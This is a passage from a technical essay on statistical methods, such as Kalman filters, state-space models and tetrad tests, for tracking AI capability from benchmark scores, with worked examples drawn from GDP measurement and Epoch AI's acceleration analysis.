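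Replacing a benchmark is harder than skipping one because the new benchmark's intercept and loading are unknown, and estimating them requires dates on which it overlaps with the old benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends anchor items, which the fit holds constant, like Zhu's anchor benchmarks. Without such links, the general ability scores from the first and second versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard of language models are not comparable. In a filter, constant anchors prevent a change of tests from looking like a shock to capability. But if an anchor's questions leak, it becomes easier over time, and holding its difficulty constant makes the higher scores look like gains in capability.

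### Estimating the drift and the variances

The worked example took the drift and the variances as known, but they can be estimated from the filter's surprises. If the parameters are right, the surprise at the second date comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.33 + 2 = 4.33. With a drift of 2, the surprise was 3.67. With a drift of 4, it would have been 1.67, and the readings would have been about 3.4 times as probable. Maximum likelihood multiplies such probabilities over all the dates and chooses the parameters that make the whole sequence most probable. A single date provides very little information about the drift, because one large shock would explain the surprise just as well.

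Aruoba and colleagues used Bayesian simulation instead. They started with a range of plausible values for each parameter. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm then proposed random changes to the parameters and accepted or rejected each one according to how well the new values fitted the data and the starting ranges, producing thousands of plausible parameter sets. For these sets, they drew possible histories of true growth with a simulation smoother, a version of the Kalman smoother that generates random paths instead of one best path. The spread of the paths includes uncertainty about the parameters, which a single maximum-likelihood fit would leave out. The repetition is practical because, according to *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering and Smoothing* (2024), the computation needed for filtering and smoothing grows only in proportion to the number of observations.

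### S-shaped scores

The ordinary filter works with logit scores, but to keep Epoch's S-curve the evaluator needs a nonlinear filter.

The extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with its tangent at the predicted capability. For example, ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 145.4. If the predicted capability is 150 with a variance of 4, the expected score is 72%, and the curve rises there by 4.2 percentage points per index point, which the filter uses as the loading. If the error has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points and the model scores 80%, the updated estimate is 151.6 with a variance of 0.37. At a prediction of 174, the curve is almost flat, so a score with the same error would reduce the variance only from 4 to 3.99. Even if the error's standard deviation were 0.3 points, as Epoch's assumption about noise implies, the variance would fall only to about 3.6. The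 estimate would therefore depend mainly on other benchmarks or on the filter's own prediction.

The tangent is a poor approximation when capability is far from its predicted value. A particle filter avoids using a tangent by simulating thousands of possible capability values, moving each according to the state equation, and giving more weight to those that fit the observed scores well.

*Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (Snellman, 2026) compares a neural network with the ordinary Kalman filter on simulated data with one latent factor and various departures from linear equations and normal errors. The network estimated the factor more accurately on most of the datasets, often by 20%. But it trained on 800 time periods per dataset, far more than any series of AI releases provides.

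### Two steps or one

A brief literature search found no published Kalman filter or other state-space fit to AI benchmark scores, though one may exist. The closest was *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which combines the best published scores in seven domains and smooths the result with an exponentially weighted average. With a weight of 0.5, each new value is half the latest figure and half the previous smoothed value. A Kalman filter without drift would converge to the same update if the shock variance were half the error variance. Because the average has no drift term, it lags behind a steadily rising series. At the end of 2024, the index was 0.748 before smoothing and 0.741 after. The index also has the bias of a running maximum because it uses the best published scores.

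Researchers usually estimate capability trends in two steps. Ho and colleagues, for example, estimated each AI model's capability without using release dates, then fitted a straight line over time to the models that were the best at release. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 on their scale.

Leaving time out of the first step helps when the question is whether progress has changed speed. If the capability estimates then lie close to a straight line, the fit did not pull them towards it. A filter, by contrast, pulls every estimate towards its prediction, so a badly chosen state equation could partly hide a real jump.

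The disadvantage is that the second step usually ignores the uncertainty in the first step's estimates. Epoch AI fits its trends by least squares with equal weights, so GPT-4, whose interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, counts as much as Gemini 3 Pro, whose interval is less than half as wide. Least squares also treats the errors as independent, whereas an error in one benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the capability estimate of every AI model scored on it. Zhu carries some of this uncertainty forward by computing the price index once for each random draw of capabilities, then combining the results with Rubin's rules, which add the variance between draws to the average variance within them.

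METR's usual method estimates a time horizon for each AI model, then fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does both steps at once, using a single Bayesian model in which ability follows a curve over time. Four shapes of curve fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The average forecast date for reaching a time horizon of one month was September 2028 with a straight line and November 2027 with a quadratic curve. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. With a curve that levels off, AI models almost never reached either horizon.

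A Kalman filter would not show which of these forecasts is right. It requires no fixed curve, but it forecasts by adding the drift to the latest level, with an interval that widens as future shocks accumulate.

### Epoch's estimate of a speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI used the two-step method for its prominent claim that the best score on its index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 AI models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI relaxed its usual rules on release dates and numbers of scores to include enough early models. It reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change the conclusions.

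Epoch AI used a running maximum of the index to identify 17 frontier models. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The growth rate was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI randomly resampled the data with replacement and repeated the fit.

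| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The bent line also had a lower AIC than a single straight line (43.6 against 48.8). AIC measures misfit and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower is better. Epoch AI converts the difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of a break. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because seventeen points are few for a model with four parameters. The standard small-sample correction to AIC reduces the ratio to between 2 and 4, depending on how one counts the parameters. Searching 5,000 dates also makes a convincing bend more likely to appear by chance.

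Ho and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own scale. Growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, again with a break in April 2024, and the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for detection. They also tested the method on simulated data, where they say it reliably detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But when growth was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. They describe the method as ad hoc and suggest that time-series methods might do better.

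A state-space model could address this by letting the drift vary, with a second state equation in which each period's drift equals the last one plus a small shock. The smoother would then estimate the growth rate at every date, with an interval, without assuming a single break. The strength of the evidence for a change in drift also depends on the size of the shocks to capability itself. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 3 index points a year. Even with perfect measurement, the difference in average growth between two two-year periods would then have a standard error of 3 points a year, and the observed difference of about 7 would be fairly strong evidence of a change in drift. If the standard deviation were 5, the same difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A straight-line fit treats departures from the line as temporary, so it misses this source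 of uncertainty.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses some weaknesses of the first analysis. It compares eight growth curves by how well they predict later data and defines the series in four ways. One uses only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which largely avoids selecting models by score. Another draws straight lines between record-setting releases, so that more frequent releases don't automatically look like faster progress. The broad conclusions are the same in all four.

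Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. For all three, the best description was one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

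### Could new benchmarks have caused it?

Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these benchmarks could have shifted what the index measures towards the skills reasoning models are best at. Progress on the index would then speed up even if progress averaged over a fixed range of skills did not.

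Epoch's own comparisons give the essay some support. WeirdML is a single benchmark whose content didn't change in 2024, and it shows no acceleration. In the mathematics index, only one component dates from before 2024, and it separates AI models less sharply than the later ones. The essay's author thinks the bend in this index is smaller than in the main index, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

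Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, but the essay also disputes that this is independent confirmation. METR's suite combines very short software tasks, roughly the easiest quarter, with longer ones, and AI models moved past the short tasks at about the time the trend bends. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would produce a bend at that point. The time horizons and the index could therefore share a fault, just as two benchmarks can.

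New benchmarks can also affect the estimate through regularisation, which reduces the essay's estimate of the ratio of newer to older slopes from about 2 to 1.5. If the unregularised ratio is right, the fit understates the newer slopes by a quarter relative to the older ones, and it has to exaggerate the capability gaps between recent models by about a third to match their scores. That would account for part of an 85% speed-up but not all of it. The unregularised ratio may itself be too high, because slopes estimated from sparse data without regularisation can be too steep.

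The evidence from WeirdML is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI points out that it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks. It also suggests that the result may arise because developers have not focused their recent training on WeirdML's setting, in which AI models get five attempts and no outside tools. If so, the acceleration is real but limited to the kinds of task that developers trained for. Epoch AI warns that it may not extend beyond mathematics and programming.

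An evaluator could test the objection by re-estimating each AI model's capability using only benchmarks that existed before its release, or by fitting the whole series to a fixed set of benchmarks with broad coverage before and after April 2024. The second test would be difficult with existing data, because most older benchmarks are saturated and few early models have scores on the newer ones.

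## Checking identification when capability and errors move over time

Two benchmarks can sometimes identify the factor if they are measured repeatedly, though not if they are measured only once. If each error lasts for only one date and is unrelated to the shocks that move the factor, any correlation between scores at different dates comes from the factor. Two benchmarks can then be enough, even if their errors on the same date are correlated.

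### What earlier scores add

Take the spending-based and income-based estimates of US output growth, and suppose that each equals true growth plus an error. True growth follows this state equation:

growth_t = average + persistence × (growth_t−1 − average) + shock_t

Persistence is the share of unusually high or low growth that carries over to the next quarter. At 0, one quarter's growth is unrelated to the next quarter's. At 1, growth has no tendency to return to an average. A series like this is called a random walk, and the earlier state equation treats AI capability as one.

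Suppose true growth has a persistence of 0.5 and a shock variance of 6, so its variance is 6 / (1 − 0.5²) = 8. The error variances are 3 for spending and 2 for income, and the error covariance is 1. The covariance between the two estimates within a quarter is then 8 + 1 = 9, but we can't tell from the 9 alone how much comes from growth and how much from the shared error.

We can find the error covariance from the covariances between quarters. The covariance between an estimate in one quarter and either estimate in the next is 4, and over two quarters it is 2. Each additional quarter multiplies the covariance by the persistence, so the persistence is 2/4 = 0.5. Dividing 4 by 0.5 gives the variance of true growth, 8. The remaining 1 in the covariance between the two estimates in the same quarter is the error covariance.

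This calculation, 4 × 4 / 2 = 8, applies the three-benchmark formula to three consecutive quarters instead of three benchmarks. The method fails if persistence is zero, because all the covariances between quarters are then zero. That leaves only two variances and one covariance to determine four unknowns.

A random walk has no fixed variance, so an evaluator who models capability as one has to use changes in scores. In the earlier filter example with correlated errors, the shock variance was 1, both error variances were 4 and the error covariance was 2. An error that raises a score at one date increases the change up to that date and reduces the next change by the same amount. The change in A therefore has a covariance of −2 with the next change in B, and reversing the sign gives the error covariance. Changes in A and B over the same period have a covariance of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and subtracting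 twice the error covariance gives the shock variance of 1.

### Five error structures for US output

Aruoba and colleagues (2016) applied this reasoning to 208 quarters of US data, from 1960 to 2011. They considered five assumptions about the errors. The second column below shows how many variances and covariances of the shocks and errors each assumption leaves free.

| Assumption about the errors | Free parameters | Identified | Estimated persistence |
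|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other and of the shocks | 3 | Yes | 0.53 |
| May correlate with each other | 4 | Yes | 0.62 |
| May correlate with each other and with the shocks | 6 | No | – |
| May correlate with both, but one variance ratio is fixed at 0.80 | 5 | Yes | 0.57 |
| May correlate with both, and unemployment is a third indicator | 8 | Yes | 0.58 |

These figures are higher than the raw correlations of 0.33 for spending and 0.47 for income, because short-lived errors increase the variance of each series but not its covariances between quarters. In the example above, the spending estimate has a correlation of 4/11 = 0.36 with its previous value, although true persistence is 0.5. (The correlations of 0.56 and 0.70 reported earlier for this study describe the smoothed estimates, not the persistence parameter in the state equation.)

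When Aruoba and colleagues allowed the two errors to correlate, they estimated an error covariance of 1.43. The error variances were 3.86 for spending and 2.70 for income, so the correlation was about 0.44. Their estimates assuming independent errors had smaller error variances, 2.32 and 1.68, and a larger variance for shocks to true growth, 6.90 instead of 5.17. If the errors really are correlated, some of the movement attributed to true growth in the simpler model was shared error.

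The data give little basis for choosing between these two models. Their median log-likelihoods were −950.4 and −949.5, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Even with 208 quarters, the covariances between quarters are noisy. The spending series has a correlation of 0.33 with its own value one quarter earlier and 0.27 with its value two quarters earlier. Dividing the second by the first gives a persistence of 0.82, while the same calculation for income gives 0.57. The fitted models combine all the covariances, which is more precise than using one ratio, but they also rely on the state equation being right.

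### When errors move with the shocks

Both models assume that the errors are unrelated to shocks to true growth. Aruoba and colleagues had reason to doubt this because the gap between the spending and income estimates varies with the business cycle. Errors in AI evaluation scores could also be related to changes in true capability. An AI model with an unusual design might work poorly with the existing harness, so its scores would understate a real advance. Or a developer might prepare harder for the tests when it has a strong new model to promote.

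Allowing the shock to be correlated with the errors leaves six free parameters: the shock variance, two error variances, the error covariance, and the covariance of the shock with each error. Once persistence is known, the data provide only five equations. Three come from the variances of the two estimates and their covariance within a quarter. The other two come from the covariances of current growth with the previous quarter's spending and income estimates. Covariances over longer gaps only multiply those two by the persistence again, so they add no new equations.

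The result is a range of solutions that fit equally well. The table below shows two of them.

| | Errors unrelated to shocks | Errors related to shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shock variance | 6 | 6.75 |
| Error variance, spending | 3 | 4 |
| Error variance, income | 2 | 3 |
| Error covariance | 1 | 2 |
| Covariance of the shock with each error | 0 | −1 |
| *Implied variance of the spending estimate* | 11 | 11 |
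| *Implied variance of the income estimate* | 10 | 10 |
| *Implied covariance within a quarter* | 9 | 9 |
| *Implied covariance one quarter apart* | 4 | 4 |

In the right-hand column, true growth has a variance of 6.75 / 0.75 = 9. The spending estimate's variance is 9 + 4 − 2 = 11, where the −2 is twice the covariance between growth and the error. The income estimate's variance is 9 + 3 − 2 = 10. The two estimates' covariance is 9 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 9, and their covariance one quarter apart is 0.5 × (9 − 1) = 4. These match the left-hand column, as do the covariances over longer gaps.

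A third solution has a shock variance of 5.25, error variances of 2 and 1, shock-error covariances of +1, and an error covariance of zero. So the data aren't enough to tell whether the two estimates share an error.

The Kalman gains are the same in all these solutions, so the filter gives the same estimate of current growth. Once the filter has settled, however, the variance of that estimate is 1.32 for the left-hand column and 2.32 for the right-hand one. An evaluator could therefore have a well-determined filtered estimate but be unable to tell from the data how accurate it is. The smoother's estimates, unlike the filter's, differ between the solutions, because its revisions are about 1.8 times as large under the right-hand one.

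### Fixing a ratio or adding unemployment

Aruoba and colleagues tried two ways to choose among the solutions. One was to fix the ratio of the variance of true growth to the variance of the spending estimate. This ratio is 8/11, or 0.73, in the left-hand column above and 9/11, or 0.82, in the right-hand one, so fixing it selects a solution. They thought a value slightly below 1 was most natural and used 0.80, but also tried values from 0.65 to 1.15.

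With the ratio at 0.80, the Kalman gains were 0.59 for income and 0.23 for spending. Income gets more weight mainly because its estimated error variance is smaller, 2.36 compared with 3.90 for spending.

The choice of ratio does not affect the study's main finding that growth is more persistent than it appears in the raw spending data. In the maximum-likelihood estimates, moving the ratio from 0.75 to 0.90 leaves persistence at 0.557 but raises the variance of true growth and both error variances by 1.83 each, the same trade-off as in the example.

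The ratio does affect another of the paper's conclusions. At a ratio of 0.80, the estimated covariances between the shock and the errors were −0.69 for spending and −0.38 for income, and both interquartile ranges excluded zero. Aruoba and colleagues concluded that the two simpler models were unsatisfactory. But at a ratio of 0.75, both ranges included zero, so this evidence against the simpler models depends on a ratio the researchers chose by judgement.

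The other approach adds the change in the unemployment rate as a third indicator. The unemployment rate comes from household surveys, while most of the data behind the two growth estimates come from businesses, and it needs no price adjustment. The model assumes that the indicator's error is unrelated to the errors in the growth estimates, but allows it to be related to the shocks.

Under the assumption, dividing the covariance of unemployment with the next quarter's growth by the persistence gives unemployment's covariance with true growth in its own quarter. If unemployment's covariance with the spending estimate in that quarter is different, true growth and the spending error must be correlated. Suppose an extra point of growth lowers the unemployment change by 0.5 points. If unemployment's error is unrelated to the shocks, the left-hand solution implies a covariance of −4 with spending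 in the same quarter. The right-hand solution, adjusted to match the covariances between quarters, implies −3.5, so the data can now distinguish the two solutions.

The three-indicator model gave shock-error covariances of −1.10 for spending and −0.82 for income. Its results were most similar to those of the two-indicator model with a ratio of 0.82, which Aruoba and colleagues took as support for their chosen ratio of 0.80. This support is weaker than it looks because the Bayesian estimates also depend on the starting ranges for the parameters. Fitting the three-indicator model by maximum likelihood gave a persistence of 0.67 and a shock variance of 3.83, compared with 6.96 in the Bayesian fit. Together with the raw variance of the spending series, the maximum likelihood estimates imply a ratio of about 0.57.

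Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues (2018), in *Can GDP measurement be further improved?*, proposed using successive releases of the same statistic instead. They distinguish "noise", an error unrelated to the true value, from "news", information the statisticians didn't yet have. If an early estimate contains noise, a later revision tends to correct it, so the revision is partly predictable. If the early estimate was the best possible forecast from incomplete information, nothing known at the time could have predicted the revision. Such a forecast also varies less than the truth, which would put the variance ratio above 1. Because the pattern of revisions helps to separate these cases, the researchers could avoid some of the assumptions that Aruoba and colleagues needed.

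The 2018 version of *Can GDP Measurement Be Further Improved?* found spending releases more informative than income releases, whereas Aruoba and colleagues gave income more weight. The published version (2022) calls early income estimates "quite informative", but its combined series still follows spending-based growth more closely than Aruoba and colleagues' series does. The weight each indicator should get is therefore sensitive to the assumptions about its errors.

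An AI evaluator could get something like successive releases by scoring the same model again after correcting an answer key or adding runs. This would help with errors that these changes affect. It wouldn't reveal leaked answers, because a model that has learned them would have the same advantage each time.

### Benchmark errors that last

The GDP models all assume that errors last only one quarter, and there is some evidence for this. Subtracting the income estimate from the spending estimate removes true growth and leaves the difference between their errors. This difference in one quarter explains only about 4% of its variation in the next. But the subtraction also removes any error that affects both estimates equally, so this check can't rule out a lasting error that they share.

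For AI benchmarks, the main concern is shared error that persists. A developer's next model usually trains on much of the same text as its last one, so leaked questions keep raising scores. Preparation for a test format also carries over, and a harness that suits one family of models may do so for years. Luck in which questions a benchmark contains can persist too, because if a model happens to know the topics on a fixed test, later versions probably will as well. Random variation between runs is the error most likely to affect only a single date.

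An error that persists over time undermines the calculation that uses covariances between dates. In the first example, suppose the shared error still has a variance of 1 but has the same persistence as growth, 0.5. The covariance between the two estimates becomes 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 over one quarter and 2.25 over two. The formula then gives 4.5 × 4.5 / 2.25 = 9 for the variance of growth, which wrongly includes all of the shared error.

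The history of AI evaluation is also too short to give a useful estimate of how quickly an error fades. Epoch AI's trend analysis identified only 17 frontier models, and with that many observations, a correlation between successive values has a standard error of about 0.24.

### Drift shared by every benchmark

The hardest case is a shared error that keeps growing. Suppose this error affects each benchmark in proportion to the benchmark's loading on capability, as general practice did in the static case, so the scores depend only on the sum of capability and the error. Suppose also that capability and the error follow random walks with drift and independent shocks. The three explanations below then imply the same distribution of scores on every benchmark at every date.

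| Drift in capability | Drift in shared error | Shock variance, capability | Shock variance, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In each row, the drifts add up to 1.5 and the shock variances to 1. A Kalman filter would track only the sum of the two components, so an evaluator couldn't use it to tell how much of the growth is real. Looking at changes instead of levels doesn't help, because the changes in both components have zero persistence, and the GDP method also fails in that case.

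Acceleration on a capability scale like that of Ho and colleagues could come from faster progress, faster growth in the shared error, or both.

Adjusting for release dates doesn't separate real improvement from inflated scores either, because it removes real improvement along with any inflation, as Zhu (2026) acknowledges in *One Capability or Many?*. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor. Removing each benchmark's trend with release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop, from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, includes zero. Zhu suggests testing an old and a new model at the same time, under the same conditions, to separate improvement from inflation. That would deal with changes in the harness, but the new model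 would keep any advantage from leaked questions.

In Zhu's price index, removing the six benchmarks flagged for possible contamination roughly halved the contribution of rising capability under two of the three treatments of measurement error. Zhu reports that developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten anchor benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. The comparison between old and new models therefore relies most on the benchmarks where developers have the most influence over the published results.

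If the shared error doesn't affect all benchmarks in proportion to their loadings, the evaluator will see trends that don't match the loadings. Suppose A and C both have a loading of 1, but A rises by 1.5 units a year and C by 1.0. One factor with constant intercepts can't produce that difference. But the evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether leaks are inflating A, whether A requires a real skill that is improving faster, or whether something is holding C down.

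A benchmark known to be free of the shared error, such as one with newly written secret questions, could help separate capability from that error. A single table of scores required two such benchmarks, but one can be enough with repeated measurements, because they distinguish its short-lived errors from lasting changes in capability. The variance of its lasting changes, and their covariance with those of the other benchmarks, then determine its loading. Dividing its trend by that loading gives the drift in capability. This works only if the benchmark's difficulty stays constant and its own errors don't persist.

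### Two components without labels

The outlook is slightly better if both components tend to return to a trend, but at different speeds. Suppose one has a variance of 8 and a persistence of 0.9, and the other has a variance of 2 and a persistence of 0.3. If A and B both have a loading of 1 and their remaining errors are short-lived, the covariance between a score on A and a later score on B is

8 × 0.9^*k* + 2 × 0.3^*k*

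where *k* is the number of periods between them. This gives 7.80, 6.66, 5.89 and 5.26 for the first four gaps. No single persistence could produce this pattern, since the ratio of each value to the one before rises from 0.85 to 0.89. The four covariances are enough to determine both variances and both persistences.

The evaluator can't tell from the covariances which component is capability. The combined factor's correlation with capability is √0.8, or 0.89, if capability is the component with a variance of 8, but only √0.2, or 0.45, if it is the one with a variance of 2. The more persistent component isn't necessarily capability. Models rarely lose abilities from one generation to the next, but the effects of leaked data can last just as long. The evaluator needs outside evidence, such as whether one component jumps when a harness changes. If the two components are equally persistent, the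 evaluator can't even separate them, because the covariances depend only on their total variance.

### Resetting the scale each period

An evaluator can also create a false pattern by redefining the unit of capability at every date. Francesco Agostinelli and Matthew Wiswall warned about this in their 2016 work on children's skills. Researchers in that field often reset the mean or spread of skill, or its relation to one particular test, at each age. Setting one of these once is harmless, but resetting it at every age restricts how skill can grow and can bias estimates of what makes it grow.

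Suppose the capabilities of several developers' models have a variance of 1 in one year. By the next year, each developer has improved by 2 units plus an independent shock with a variance of 3, so the variance across developers is now 4. A developer who was one unit ahead is still one unit ahead on average.

Suppose the evaluator now standardises each year's models to mean 0 and variance 1. The average improvement of 2 units disappears. The second year's values are also divided by 2, the new standard deviation, so a lead of 1 in the first year predicts a lead of only 0.5 in the second, as if leads halved within a year. A Kalman filter with the random-walk state equation would be wrong in a different way, because it assumes that a lead carries over in full, which is no longer true of the rescaled values.

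How much a normalisation distorts the estimates depends on the equation for growth. *Normalizations and misspecification* (Freyberger, 2021) examines scale and location restrictions that look harmless in models of skill formation. *Identification of dynamic latent factor models of skill formation with translog production* (Del Bono, Kinsler and Pavan, 2022) compares two common formulas for how current skills and other inputs produce later skills. With the more flexible formula, translog, the estimated effect of an intervention doesn't depend on the normalisation as long as researchers express the effect in units of a meaningful outcome, but with the other, CES, the usual normalisations change the estimate.

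For AI models, it is safer to set the capability scale's zero and unit once, as Epoch AI does, and use anchor benchmarks to keep them the same over time. Leaked anchor questions would still distort the scale.

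## Testing a fitted factor for shared errors

After fitting the factor, we can sometimes tell from the scores that errors we assumed were independent are correlated, but a test that finds no such correlation doesn't prove independence, because some shared errors can't be detected from the correlations between scores.

### The tetrad test

The quickest test needs only the correlations among four benchmarks, A, B, C and D. The evaluator divides the benchmarks into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and each time multiplies the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. With one factor and independent errors, every product contains each loading once, so all three equal 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3024. The shared error between A and B raises only the product that includes their correlation.

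| Product | Independent errors | Shared error between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| r_AB × r_CD | 0.3024 | 0.3444 |
| r_AC × r_BD | 0.3024 | 0.3024 |
| r_AD × r_BC | 0.3024 | 0.3024 |

The difference between two of these products is a tetrad difference. In a real sample it is never exactly zero, so the evaluator compares it with its standard error. Wishart proposed such a test in 1928 for normally distributed scores, and Bollen extended it to other distributions in 1990, according to *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). With 100 unrelated AI models, the standard error of the difference between the first two products is about 0.054, so a difference of 0.042 could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time would take roughly 1,400 models. In most AI score tables, the tetrad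 test will therefore detect only very large shared errors.

Even with unlimited data, the pattern would not identify the cause, because a shared error between C and D would also raise only the first product. Two related abilities would also have this effect, for example if A and B measured programming while C and D measured mathematics. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2012) lists what different structures imply when scores depend linearly on the factors. Two abilities with two benchmarks each leave exactly one pair of products equal, as in the table. If three benchmarks measure one ability and the fourth measures another, all three products are equal, so the test would not detect that the fourth measures a different ability.

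Ying and colleagues show that the tetrad test can also fail without any shared error if two of the four scores have a curved relationship with the factor. Suppose A and B level off for the best AI models, so that each score includes a term of −0.22 × factor². If the factor is normally distributed, these terms add 2 × 0.22², or about 0.10, to the covariance of A and B, as much as the leak adds in the running example. With that much curvature, both benchmarks stop rising about two standard deviations above the average model, which is a realistic degree of saturation. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test on logit scores before concluding that two benchmarks share an error. Ying and colleagues also propose a more general test that allows for curves, but it too can miss dependence.

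A larger suite allows many more tests. Twelve benchmarks give 495 sets of four and 1,485 tetrad differences, and about 74 of these would look significant at the 5% level by chance. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* corrects for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A tetrad difference must then exceed 4.15 standard errors instead of 1.96, which makes moderate shared errors even harder to find. A better approach is to test only the pairs that the evaluator listed in advance as likely to share an error.

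### Residual correlations

The next test compares each observed correlation with the one the fitted model implies. If we fit all four benchmarks by maximum likelihood with unlimited data, assuming independent errors, the largest gap is not between A and B, where one might expect it.

| Pair | Observed correlation | Fitted correlation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.820 | 0.819 | 0.001 |
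| A and C | 0.630 | 0.631 | −0.001 |
| A and D | 0.540 | 0.543 | −0.003 |
| B and C | 0.560 | 0.567 | −0.007 |
| B and D | 0.480 | 0.487 | −0.007 |
| C and D | 0.420 | 0.376 | 0.044 |

The largest gap between observed and fitted correlations is for C and D, whose errors are independent. Maximum likelihood fits strong correlations most closely, so it raises the loadings of A and B to 0.96 and 0.86 to match their correlation of 0.82. The loadings of C and D fall to 0.66 and 0.57, which makes their fitted correlation too low. An evaluator who then let the errors of C and D correlate would get a perfect fit but the wrong loadings. Adding many benchmarks with independent errors would fix this, because the factor would depend less on A and B, and the gap for that pair would approach the true 0.10.

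Evaluators can also subtract the score that the factor predicts from each AI model's actual score on each benchmark, then correlate these residuals between benchmarks. But the residuals are not independent, because the factor estimate comes from the same scores. If the estimate is the average of *p* standardised scores, each model's residuals add up to zero, and the residuals' average correlation between benchmarks is about −1/(*p* − 1) even if the errors are independent.

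Krakauer removed the first principal component from scores on five benchmarks. The ten residual correlations had a mean of −0.24, and seven were negative, which he interpreted as evidence of group factors. But the benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it was almost the same as removing their average. With five benchmarks, that alone would produce a mean correlation of about −0.25. The negative mean is therefore not evidence of specialisation, although the individual correlations may still contain information about it.

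For this reason, *A comparison of the polytomous Rasch analysis output of RUMM2030 and R* recommends judging each residual correlation against the average of all of them. It cites a simulation study that suggests accepting correlations below the average plus 0.2. If the average is −1/(*p* − 1), where *p* is the number of benchmarks, the cut-off is −0.05 for five benchmarks and 0.11 for twelve.

The evaluator can also avoid the negative bias by leaving the pair being tested out of the factor estimate. To check A and B, the evaluator estimates the factor from C and D only, so neither A's nor B's error enters the estimate. But C and D measure capability imperfectly, so some capability remains in the residuals of both A and B, which biases their correlation upward. In the running example, those residuals correlate at 0.51 with independent errors and at 0.69 with the shared error.

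*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) deals with this problem in a study of the criteria that graders use to mark AI answers. It simulates data from a fitted model with independent errors, repeats the whole analysis on each simulated dataset, and flags a pair of criteria only if its residual correlation is larger than 95% of the simulated ones. This is sensible because it accounts for small samples and every step of the analysis. But it would still have trouble detecting the shared error in A, B, C and D. Simulations from the fitted model in the table would give a typical correlation of 0.67 between A and B, just below the actual 0.69, because the fitted loadings already include most of the shared error.

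van Bork (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, proves a related condition that needs no simulation. If one factor with independent errors produced the scores, the correlation between two benchmarks must move closer to zero once the other benchmarks are held fixed. This condition is too weak to help here. The correlation between A and B falls from 0.82 to 0.69, as the condition requires, and it would still fall if their errors were perfectly correlated.

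### Few models with both scores

Residual correlations are especially unreliable when few AI models have scores on both benchmarks. Their standard error is roughly 1/√*n*, which is 0.22 for 20 models and 0.10 for 100. The errors of A and B correlate at 0.38, so with 20 models, even an evaluator who knew each model's capability exactly could easily miss the shared error. Zhu's study of AI prices had this problem. Evaluators can seldom check whether errors persist from one generation of tests to the next, because few models have scores on both old and new benchmarks.

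There is much more data within a single benchmark, because every AI model usually answers every question. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calculated residual correlations between questions. The mean was 0.004 for HellaSwag and 0.002 for GSM8K, and only about 1% of HellaSwag pairs exceeded 0.20 after an adjustment for the average. The paper attributes these pairs to shared templates or topics. These results are good evidence that few questions duplicate one another, but not evidence about errors shared between benchmarks. This analysis would also count a leak that helped equally on every HellaSwag question as ability.

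### Improving the fit one pair at a time

Factor-analysis software often reports a modification index for each pair of benchmarks, which estimates how much the fit would improve if their errors were allowed to correlate. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues prove that when an omitted cause affects several scores, such as a difference in how AI models respond to a test format, the index for an affected pair generally grows in proportion to the number of AI models. A large enough sample will therefore almost certainly reveal the misfit. The indices may not identify the right pair, however, because correlated errors between A and B fit the running example as well as correlated errors between C and D.

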